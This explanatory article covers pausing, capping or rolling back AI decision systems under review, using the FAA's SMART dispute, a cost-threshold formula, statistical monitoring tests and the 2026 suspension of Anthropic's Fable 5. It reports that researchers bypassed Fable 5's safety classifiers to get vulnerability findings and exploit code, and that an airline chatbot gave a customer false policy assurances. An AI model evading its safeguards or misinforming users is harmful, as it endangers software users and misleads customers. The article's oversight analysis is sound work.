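# Pausing, limiting or reversing an AI system's decisions while it is under review

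## What an interim measure is and who can impose one

An interim measure is a temporary step that changes what an AI system may do until a review of that system ends. Public agencies and companies use software to make or shape decisions about welfare payments, diagnoses, vehicles and air traffic. When someone suspects a fault, an auditor, a regulator or a court can need months or years to find out whether there is one, and the software usually keeps running in the meantime. Anyone who wants to act before then must do so without knowing whether the system is faulty. They may raise a false alarm, by stopping a system that the review later finds sound, or a late alarm, by acting long after they had reason to or never acting at all.

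### The dispute over SMART

A dispute in the United States in autumn 2026 contains most of the elements of an interim measure. On 21 September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at the three large airports around Washington. The startup Air Space Intelligence supplies the software under a 12-year, $875 million contract. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity.

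SMART advises people and does not steer aircraft. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the Transportation Secretary and the head of the FAA, asking the FAA to pause any use of SMART until the members better understood the rollout and the plan for evaluating it (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wanted to know by 19 October whether anyone had signed a safety risk document, how the tool performed in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether controllers could override a recommendation after their own managers had accepted it.

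Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee separately asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's management of safety risks, its performance metrics and its deployment strategy (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). One of their worries was that the software might "hallucinate safety-critical information", meaning present invented facts as real (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

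Neither letter bound the FAA. On 10 November, the agency extended SMART to the airspace of all the country's 22 en route centers. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national use, and this was day 50. Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

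Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country for nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The ground stop is therefore poor evidence against the tool, though it made the lawmakers' question about outages more pressing.

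On 24 November two dozen House Democrats wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system, and set a new deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. SMART was still in national use then, more than six weeks after the request for a pause.

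### The terms

A *decision system* is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people or actions. A program that cuts a benefit without a clerk's approval qualifies. SMART is a borderline case, and whether it qualifies depends on how often managers reject its recommendations. The October letter cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. If that tendency holds in short-staffed control facilities, an advisory tool may determine most outcomes. Measuring SMART's influence on decisions requires a record of which recommendations staff accept and which they override, and the lawmakers also asked whether the FAA keeps one.

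The *operator* is the agency or company that uses the system to make decisions, here the FAA. The developer may be someone else, here Air Space Intelligence. A *review* is an audit, investigation or lawsuit meant to establish whether the system is faulty or unlawful, such as the audit that the committee members asked GAO to carry out. The suspension that the other letter sought would have been an *interim measure*. Such measures come in a few forms:

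- A *pause* stops the system, or one kind of its decisions, altogether. The October letter sought a pause of all of SMART; in an Australian case, officials stopped only certain decisions to cut off jobseekers' payments.
- A *cap* lets the system run within limits, such as fewer cases, fewer places or human approval. Holding SMART to the three Washington-area airports until its evaluation ended would have been a cap.
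- A *rollback* returns to an earlier version of the system, or to the method that came before it. Before SMART, the FAA closed off bad weather in large rectangular blocks of airspace, as Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, explain, and a rollback would bring those blocks back.

Each of these needs a *fallback*, meaning whatever decides the cases while the system is paused or limited. SMART's fallback is traffic managers who plan without its recommendations.

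How much is lost during a pause depends largely on how good the fallback is. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and a little under 14,400 gallons in total. By those figures, little would have been lost by pausing the tool during the Washington phase. Pausing it now that it covers the whole country would presumably mean losing more, but the FAA has published nothing that would let an outsider weigh that loss against the risk of a bad recommendation.

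### Software, rules and past decisions

A call to "reverse" an AI system can refer to the software version, the rule or policy the software applies, or the individual decisions it has already produced. Changing one does not change the others.

*Reinstatement* means returning a person, temporarily or permanently, to the position they were in before a contested decision. It takes a separate order and separate work from restoring old software or withdrawing a policy. Suppose a benefits agency installs a new version of its software, which applies a policy of ending payments after two missed appointments, and the software ends the payments of 3,000 people. Reinstalling the old version does not help if it applies the same policy. Withdrawing the policy helps future claimants only once a programmer has removed it from the code. In either case, the 3,000 people remain unpaid until the agency reopens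 their files.

An operator may agree to fix an AI system without undoing the harm it caused, so the person harmed may need an outside body to order a remedy. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of responses to AI incidents, describes a Canadian example. A chatbot on Air Canada's website assured a customer that he could fly first and claim the discount for bereaved passengers later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and he paid full fare. Air Canada said it would update the chatbot, but it kept its policy and refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

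### Why reviews are slow

A reviewer begins without the evidence, because the operator or the developer holds it. The October letter asked for safety documents, test results and the identity of the AI models inside SMART, all of which had to come from the FAA. Forty-six days later, House Democrats were still waiting for substantive evidence of validation. Sometimes the data do not exist. If an operator has kept no log of overrides, for example, a reviewer has to start one and wait for entries to accumulate.

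The expert work then takes time, partly because a rare fault may not appear in a small sample. SMART helped reroute between three and four flights a day in its first phase, so a 90-day evaluation at that rate would cover about 320 reroutes. A fault that occurs once in a thousand reroutes would have about a 70% chance of not appearing in that sample. Testing on historical or simulated traffic can shorten the wait, but somebody has to build the test and show that it resembles real operations.

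Hearings and rights of reply lengthen a review further. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a September audit of the FAA's modernization program, includes the Transportation Department's comments as an appendix, along with GAO's evaluation of them. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, it gave OpenAI 20 days to report what measures it had taken, and its investigation was still open when the service returned that spring. Some of this delay is useful, because a reviewer who skips the reply is more likely to condemn a sound system. But a review that is fair to the operator takes time, and interim measures exist to protect other people in the meantime.

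### Who can act

The operator can act fastest. It controls the system, usually needs nobody's permission, and can change the software, its own policies and past decisions together. It also has the most to lose by admitting a fault, and it can lift a measure as freely as it imposed one. Popchanovska's team recount how the owner of the news site CNET paused AI-written articles after errors came to light. CNET told its staff about the pause in January, and by February the press reported that it was preparing to use the tool again.

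A regulator can force an unwilling operator to act, but only with the powers its statute gives it. After a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority imposed an immediate temporary limit on the processing of Italian users' data. OpenAI responded by disabling ChatGPT in Italy, then resumed the service after remedying several of the violations, Popchanovska and colleagues report. The authority did not have to prove its whole case first. But its order concerned the handling of personal data, because that is what the authority oversees. A regulator equally worried about wrong answers might have had no comparable power.

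A court acts only when someone sues. In urgent cases it can issue a preliminary injunction, an order made before trial that requires or forbids conduct until the court decides the case. Its orders can cover the software, the policy and the treatment of individual people, and those who disobey face penalties. But judges depend on the parties' evidence and are usually reluctant to supervise technical work.

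| Who | Typical time to a first measure | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Minutes to days, if it has a working fallback | Pause, cap or roll back its own system; reopen its own decisions | Bind other operators; drop a legal duty to keep deciding cases; alter software that only the developer controls |
| Regulator | Days to months, depending on its emergency powers | Restrict or suspend a use within its field; demand information and a remedy | Act outside its statute; in most fields, decide each affected person's claim |
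| Court | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Forbid or require conduct until judgment; order reinstatement | Open a case on its own initiative; go beyond the dispute before it |

The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude, and national law shifts all of them.

SMART fits this scheme badly, which helps explain why the letters achieved so little. The FAA both operates the system and regulates aviation safety, so there is no outside regulator to step in, as there normally would be. GAO can investigate and recommend, but it cannot order the FAA to switch anything off. Individual members of Congress can ask questions, but only Congress as a whole can legislate or withhold money, and that is slow. The October letter cited a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment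 with independent review, and training for the staff who use it. The lawmakers asked whether the Transportation Department had applied those rules to SMART, but they could not enforce them. Short of a lawsuit, only the FAA or its superiors in the executive branch could pause the system quickly.

### How often restrictions follow an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues made the broadest count of responses to AI failures. They took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They used one news article for each entry and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every action the article described as a response to the incident. The model found at least one response in 6,902 entries and sorted 6,893 of those entries into 32 types, with up to five types per entry.

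Their category of corrective and restrictive actions covers disabling or withdrawing a system or feature, as well as limiting its use in a particular place or sector. It roughly corresponds to pauses, caps and rollbacks. Such actions appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. The share falls to somewhere between 14% and 18% of all 9,705 entries, but that total includes discarded articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. Investigations were more common than restrictions in every collection, at 30.1% to 42.8% of classified entries. This fits the impression that systems often keep running under review, but does not prove it, because the published totals do not show how many investigated systems also faced a restriction.

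The labels are good enough to use in aggregate, but individual ones are unreliable. For example, the CNET pause received no restriction label. An entry about ChatGPT's false claims that a Norwegian man had killed his sons received one because the same article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool. Two people who labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers agreed with the model somewhat more than with each other. However, they and the model all worked from the category names without the definitions.

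The count also probably misses many rollbacks, because lawsuits often make the news but an operator quietly reinstalling an earlier version does not. It includes only reports, so a company's promise to restrict a system can get the same label as an actual shutdown. The researchers did not test whether any of the restrictions reduced harm.

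## Deciding how strong the evidence must be

The evidence required for an interim measure should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a late one. American judges face the same problem when they rule on a preliminary injunction, and in 1986 one of them wrote the answer as a formula.

### A judge's formula

The manufacturer Hospital Products had tried to end a contract that made American Hospital Supply the exclusive US distributor of its surgical staplers. The distributor sued, and a trial judge ordered the manufacturer to honor the contract until the case was over. The manufacturer appealed and lost. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reasoned that a judge who must rule on an incomplete record should pick the course whose mistakes would cost least. That means granting the injunction only if

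P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting. Solving for P gives a threshold of Hd / (Hp + Hd). The plaintiff needs a better than even chance of winning if the harms are equal, but only a chance above 25% if a wrongful refusal would do three times as much harm as a wrongful grant.

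Posner meant the formula to summarize the factors that courts already weighed. He called it new but the analysis behind it standard, and cited a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf.

### Adding time and the cost of switching

The costs of pausing a decision system grow month by month. There is also a one-off cost of changing over, for instance to hire clerks and later to restart the software. A version of the formula for pauses therefore needs five quantities:

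- p, the probability that the system is faulty
- H, the harm per month that a pause avoids if the system is faulty
- C, the cost per month of a pause if the system is sound
- T, the length of the review in months
- K, the one-off cost of switching to the fallback and back

A fallback that makes many mistakes of its own lowers H and raises C.

Pausing a faulty system for the whole review saves H·T, pausing a sound one costs C·T, and the operator pays K either way. So a pause is worth its cost, on average, when

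p·H·T − (1 − p)·C·T − K > 0

which rearranges to

p > (C·T + K) / ((H + C)·T)

If K is zero, T cancels out and Posner's rule returns.

Take a benefits agency whose software, if faulty, does $600,000 of avoidable harm a month. Pausing it if it is sound costs $200,000 a month, and switching costs $300,000. The probability of a fault that justifies a pause then depends heavily on how long the review will take:

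| Length of review | Probability of a fault needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|
| Half a month | 100% |
| 1 month | 62.5% |
| 3 months | 37.5% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 12 months | 28% |
| No end in sight | 25% |

For a review shorter than two weeks, even certainty would not justify the switch. Over a long review, the switching cost is spread across many months, and the threshold falls towards C / (H + C), here 25%. Slow audits therefore strengthen the case for acting. On these numbers, if an operator says the auditors need another six months, that is a reason to pause the system in the meantime.

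This has a limit, because the formula assumes that every month of pause costs the same. Fallbacks get worse over time as clerks fall behind and backlogs build up. If C doubled to $400,000 after the third month, the threshold for a six-month review would be 39%, slightly above that for a three-month one. T is also a forecast, often supplied by people with a stake in the answer. The length of similar past reviews is a safer guide than an operator's promised date.

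### Irreversible harm and the option to wait

Posner counted only irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not remedy. The stapler distributor held unsold stock that the parties valued at between $10 million and almost $30 million. Damages after a trial would normally cover a loss on such stock, but the manufacturer was insolvent and might never have paid. The manufacturer risked less because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to compensate it if the injunction proved wrong.

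The same correction can change the benefits agency's threshold substantially. Suppose the agency could later repay two-thirds of the harm, leaving $200,000 a month of irreversible harm. The threshold for a six-month review would double, from 31% to 62.5%. If instead half the monthly cost of the pause were recoverable, the threshold would drop to 21%. Repair should count only if somebody will actually carry it out. Back pay does not restore a home that a claimant has lost, and a right to repayment is worth little if the agency has no record of whom it underpaid.

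The formula also leaves out an option. It compares a pause for the whole review with no pause at all, but an operator can often run a quick test first. Suppose the probability of a fault is 35%, the full review will take six months, and a test could settle the matter in one. Compared with leaving the system alone throughout, the expected benefits are:

- $180,000 from pausing for all six months without the test
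- $830,000 from pausing now, testing, and lifting the pause if the system is sound
- $945,000 from leaving the system on during the test, then pausing it if it is faulty

Waiting for the test is the better choice here, even though 35% is above the six-month threshold of 31%, because it avoids the switching cost altogether if the system is sound. Pausing during the month of testing is better only when p exceeds (C + K) / (H + C + K), or about 45%. Real tests are less decisive, so the advantage of waiting for them is smaller.

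Irreversible harm has the opposite effect. If a faulty system would do $1.8 million of harm during the month of waiting, the 45% falls to 22%. Waiting makes sense when another month would do little harm, or harm that can be repaired, and the information is likely to change the decision. It is a poor choice if people will lose their homes before the information arrives.

Delay can also destroy remedies. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) finds preliminary injunctions most useful for preserving a court's options when one party could exploit the slowness of litigation to narrow them. He is more doubtful about using them to preview the final ruling, which he thinks is worthwhile only when mistakes do little harm and transaction costs are low. For decision systems, this suggests requiring less evidence for orders that only keep later remedies possible. Even weak evidence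 can justify requiring an agency to save its decision logs and the previous version of its software, because doing so is a small burden if the system turns out to be sound.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Luther Swygert, who sat on the panel with Posner, dissented and attacked the formula. He pointed out that the majority had never put a number on any of the formula's variables, and he doubted that anyone could. He saw no reason to have the formula if it added nothing to existing law. Posner had already conceded that the factors "usually cannot be quantified" and said he did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket".

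Courts deciding whether to grant preliminary relief usually weigh the relative harms, in case they are wrong about who will win. Lichtman argues in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief* that courts are generally just as unsure of those harms, so this safeguard is also open to error.

The expected benefit of a pause rises in proportion to H and falls in proportion to C, so honest errors in estimating them tend to cancel, and using the best available averages gives the right decision on average. Bias does not cancel, and it is likely when the operator supplies the estimate of C. Errors also fail to cancel when the probability of a fault and its severity rise together, as they would if the systems most likely to be faulty also did the most damage. Multiplying their separate averages then understates the case for a pause.

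A decision-maker can also check whether different guesses would change the decision. In the six-month example, halving H to $300,000 raises the threshold to 50%, and doubling it to $1.2 million lowers the threshold to 18%. If the evidence puts p at 60%, a pause is right across that whole range, so a better estimate of H isn't needed. If p is 30%, the decision depends on H, so further inquiry should focus on estimating H.

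The harder objection is that some harms should not be measured on one scale. When faulty software stops $100,000 of valid benefits, claimants lose exactly what the agency saves, so the net harm in dollars is zero. Most people would reject that result because the money matters more to a claimant who cannot pay rent than to a treasury, but they would then have to decide how much more weight to give the claimant's loss. Lichtman has proposed that courts also count the irreparable benefits that a party gains from a mistaken ruling. *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits* (2007) replies that such benefits should count for less than irreparable injuries, because leaving them uncorrected is less troubling and they are easier to miscalculate. On that view, the agency's savings do not cancel the claimants' losses.

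Letting a system run or stopping it implies a weight for the harm, even if the official refuses to choose one. The formula can be worked backwards to find that weight. An official who believes there is a 30% chance of a fault, and still lets the agency's system run for six months, is valuing the harm at less than about $633,000 a month. Someone who could never put a price on an eviction may still be able to say whether that figure is plainly too low. I think this is the best defence of the formula, though it doesn't apply to harms that the law forbids anyone to trade against money.

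### What one alarm is worth

People tend to set p in the formula too high after a check flags a system. Suppose a regulator screens 200 decision systems, of which 2%, or four, are faulty. The check flags 95% of faulty systems and 5% of sound ones. On average, it flags 3.8 of the four faulty systems and 9.8 of the 196 sound ones, or 13.6 in total. A flagged system therefore has about a 28% chance of being faulty (3.8 out of 13.6), just short of the 31% that the benefits agency would need for a six-month review.

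A second, independent check of the systems already flagged would flag about 3.6 faulty ones and 0.5 sound ones, raising the probability of a fault to about 88%. That is enough even for a one-month review. But independence is hard to arrange. Two checks that rely on the same mislabelled files will make the same mistake. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the probability would reach only 42%.

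The share of systems that are faulty before the check matters as much as the quality of the check. If the regulator screened only systems that had already drawn credible criticism, and 20% of those were faulty, a system that triggered a single alarm would have an 83% chance of being faulty.

### Why repeated looks mislead

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so repeated testing raises the chance of at least one false alarm. For a sound system tested monthly, that chance reaches 46% after twelve independent tests (1 − 0.95¹²). More frequent testing raises it further. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common way of monitoring the AI models that companies use to grade other AI products, which is to rerun a 5% test on a rolling window each time a new observation arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

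A team that knows it will check the results twelve times can divide the 5% false-alarm rate by twelve and require much stronger evidence at each check. This doesn't work when nobody knows how long the review will last, or when an auditor wants to continue because the results so far are suggestive. In those cases the team needs an *anytime-valid* test, whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often people check and whenever they stop.

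### Testing by betting

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains such tests as a game with play money. A sceptic bets against a claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The factor by which the stake grows measures the evidence against the claim.

Suppose an operator claims that its system gets 5% of cases wrong, and an auditor suspects 10%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and checks randomly chosen cases one at a time:

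- Each error doubles the stake, because an error is twice as likely at a 10% error rate as at 5% (0.10 / 0.05).
- Each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.947 (0.90 / 0.95).

If the operator's claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain. The auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If more than one player in 20 could reach 20 and stop, the players would end up with more than 1 each on average, which cannot happen in a fair game. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds whenever the auditor chooses to stop, so the auditor can check the stake after every case.

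If the true error rate is 10%, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.0207 per case on average. It must grow by ln 20, about 3.0, for the stake to reach 20, so the alarm comes after roughly 145 audited cases, or slightly later because the last error usually pushes the stake above 20 rather than exactly to it. By then the auditor will have seen 14 or 15 errors, compared with the seven or so expected if the operator's claim were true.

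A second team can also continue the test from the evidence the first team accumulated. Auditors may choose their next cases based on earlier results, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) identifies as an advantage of these tests over classical ones. They must then keep track of which claim they are testing, because a 10% error rate among self-employed claimants does not refute a claim that the rate is 5% across all claimants.

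In this example, the stake is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a 10% error rate explains the audited cases than a 5% rate does. To get p, the auditor multiplies the initial odds of a fault by the stake and converts the result to a probability. If the initial probability is 2%, a stake of 20 raises it to only 29%, not 95%. The auditor can therefore use the cost formula to decide when to stop. Starting from 2%, the agency's six-month threshold requires a stake of about 22, or 150 cases, and its one-month threshold requires about 82, or 213 cases.

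How quickly the test detects a fault also depends on the choice of bet. If the true rate is 20%, the same test needs only about 31 cases. If it is 7%, the operator's claim is still false, but the stake shrinks on average and the test may never raise an alarm. Rare faults take a long time to establish under any bet. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.2% from a claimed 0.1% takes about 7,700 cases. At the pace SMART helped to reroute flights in its first phase, that would have taken almost six years.

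### Monitoring a system in use

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed bet with one that adapts. After each case they multiply the stake by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. The auditor's test above is the special case in which λ stays at about 1.05. Their λ grows as the error rate rises further above ε, and it may depend only on earlier cases. The guarantee holds even if the mix of cases changes, as long as the expected error rate stays within the limit at each step.

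In a test of the method on an image classifier that was given more and more pictures of an unfamiliar kind, a simple running average of errors tracked the true risk well but set off many false alarms. The betting tests' guarantee held, but they took longer to react.

Detection is slowest when a fault appears late, because the test loses part of its stake while the system performs well. If the system in the earlier example ran at 5% for its first 500 audited cases and then rose to 10%, the fixed bet would typically need about 400 extra cases just to recover its losses. Restarting the test at regular intervals avoids this but weakens the guarantee. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers both kinds of alarm. One limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the other limits only how often false alarms occur on average.

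*WATCH* also addresses alarms about harmless changes. It builds on the *conformal test martingale*, a betting test that measures how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones and bets that the unusualness is not random. Such a test can raise an alarm whenever the population changes. The paper's example is a sepsis predictor whose patients become younger, which may make prediction easier. *WATCH* reweights the old cases to resemble the new population and raises an alarm only if the predictions still look wrong. On three datasets with harmful changes, it took about 115 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, compared with roughly 475 to 810 for an older method that tracks errors directly. The guarantee holds only if the reweighting is accurate.

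All these tests depend on knowing which decisions were wrong, and finding out can mean paying an expert to reopen each file. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gets more out of a small number of expert labels by combining them with a model's guesses. Li uses a cheap AI grader on every item and an expensive one on a sample. In Li's experiments, a test that pooled all topics never found a mild fault confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore consider which groups a fault might affect before averaging over everyone.

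Some expert checking is unavoidable. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers developers who release updates based on offline tests and audit the real-world results of only some updates. A sequential test on those audits can trigger a return to the earlier version. In simulation, it raised false alarms 2.5% of the time, within the 5% limit, but the guarantee of staying within that limit assumes that the developer knows the sequential test's parameters in advance. Cheaper monitors missed cases among the unaudited releases where good offline scores no longer predicted good real-world results.

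### What has gone wrong

An alarm of this kind shows that risk has passed a limit but not why, as *CENTRY* (2026) observes of several recent monitors. The cause affects what an operator should do. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model's totals are wrong even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu separates errors in the total from errors in ranking by taking each month's number of early repayments as given and testing only whether the model picked the right loans.

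In data from 2016 to 2025, the alarm for totals went off in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The main test of the ranking relationship did not go off for either, although a more sensitive test found a weakening in the frozen model in April 2018. A wrong total means the model should be recalibrated, while a broken relationship may justify withdrawing it. Ordinary dashboards make these two problems hard to tell apart. Xu estimates that 70% to 78% of the monthly variation in the retrained model's accuracy score would have appeared even if the relationship had never changed.

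An AI grader may start scoring more harshly after its supplier updates it, which could lead a company to roll back a product that still works well. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of items that people have already graded and having the AI grader re-score them regularly. Changes in the product cannot affect those items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. This method correctly identified a real change of grader version in all 60 runs.

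### When the guarantee fails

The mathematical guarantee covers only data that meet its assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a conformal test to software that continually corrected forecasts of quantities such as weather, electricity use and traffic. They set the false-alarm rate at 5%. On ideal artificial data, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On real data to which the researchers had added no errors, all 135 runs did. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes in the world, but in a further experiment the test raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data that contained no change.

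Each alarm then made the software adjust itself more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the error about 12 times as large as without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors grew so large that the run ended early.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, traced part of the trouble to overlapping data. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes, and the test counted nearly the same evidence repeatedly. In a controlled comparison, reusing outcomes raised false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. Benefits audits could have the same problem if each month they checked a household's average income over the past year, because consecutive checks would share eleven of their twelve months. Using cases that do not overlap largely fixes this, but it means waiting longer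 for evidence.

Estimated odds are another weak point. The odds in the 5%-against-10% example are exact, but an operator testing a complicated system may have to estimate them from data. *E-valuator* (2025), which tests AI agents' work while it is still in progress, compared several ways of controlling false alarms. One method that relied on estimated odds kept false alarms within its limit on a set of medical questions but exceeded the limit on two other datasets. Before letting an alarm trigger a pause automatically, an operator should run the whole monitor on data known to be sound and count the false alarms.

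### Complaints as evidence

Outsiders usually cannot audit cases, but they may have access to complaints. The raw count means little, since it can double when the system handles twice as many people or a newspaper writes about it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of complainants with its share of the people the system handles. A group that makes up 10% of those people but 20% of complainants is over-represented by a factor of two. The researchers run a betting test for each group and require stronger evidence when they test more groups.

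A group's over-representation in complaints indicates greater harm only under some assumption about how often its members report harm. If a group accounts for 1.75 times its expected share of complaints, and its members report at most 1.25 times as often per harmful event as the average person, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they might report twice as often, the lower bound falls to 0.875, and the complaints no longer show that their risk is above average.

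Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Their betting test for twofold over-representation flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. This example favours the test because the effect was concentrated in a small group and investigators already knew from earlier case studies which illness to look for.

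Mortgage refusals were a harder case. The researchers used real loan applications from 2019 to simulate which rejected applicants would complain. With a low bar of 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on who complained. With a bar of 1.8 times, it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400. A faster, approximate test sometimes flagged the wrong groups. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had only 5% more risk than average.

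Someone also has to look at the complaints together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts the vaccine reporting system, which exists to find patterns, with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau sends each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond, but the paper's authors knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from analyzing the complaints as a whole.

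Even a well-run test of this kind would not detect a system that harms everyone equally, because it compares groups with one another. When it does flag a group, the result can raise the starting probability of a fault and show auditors which files to open first.

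## What false alarms and late alarms have cost

The threshold formula requires an estimate of the harm on each side, and past cases are the obvious source. The US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, the most prominent pause of an AI system so far, led to much argument but little measurement of its effects. Researchers have measured the effects of vaccine pauses much better. Benefits scandals in Australia and the Netherlands show what can happen when officials leave a faulty system running for years.

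### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that intercept risky requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers did this in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the requests they intercepted were harmless.

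Neither version is itself a decision system, but companies can build either into software that makes decisions. The suspension belongs here because the government acted before anyone had settled the facts.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

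The next day, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The letter required government approval before Anthropic could offer the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, even within the United States, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention a general shutdown, but the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

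Sorting users would have been hard even with more notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' internal tools and automated agents. The government seems to have expected the result. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized the models would have to go offline, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

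Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the same official, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after it went offline.

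### The arguments over the order

Anthropic is a party to the dispute and the source of most of the published technical evidence. It had a strong commercial interest in the outcome because it had already filed to list its shares.

Anthropic argued from the first evening that the order was disproportionate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent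 process set by statute.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from two competitors, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Other security experts later wrote in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

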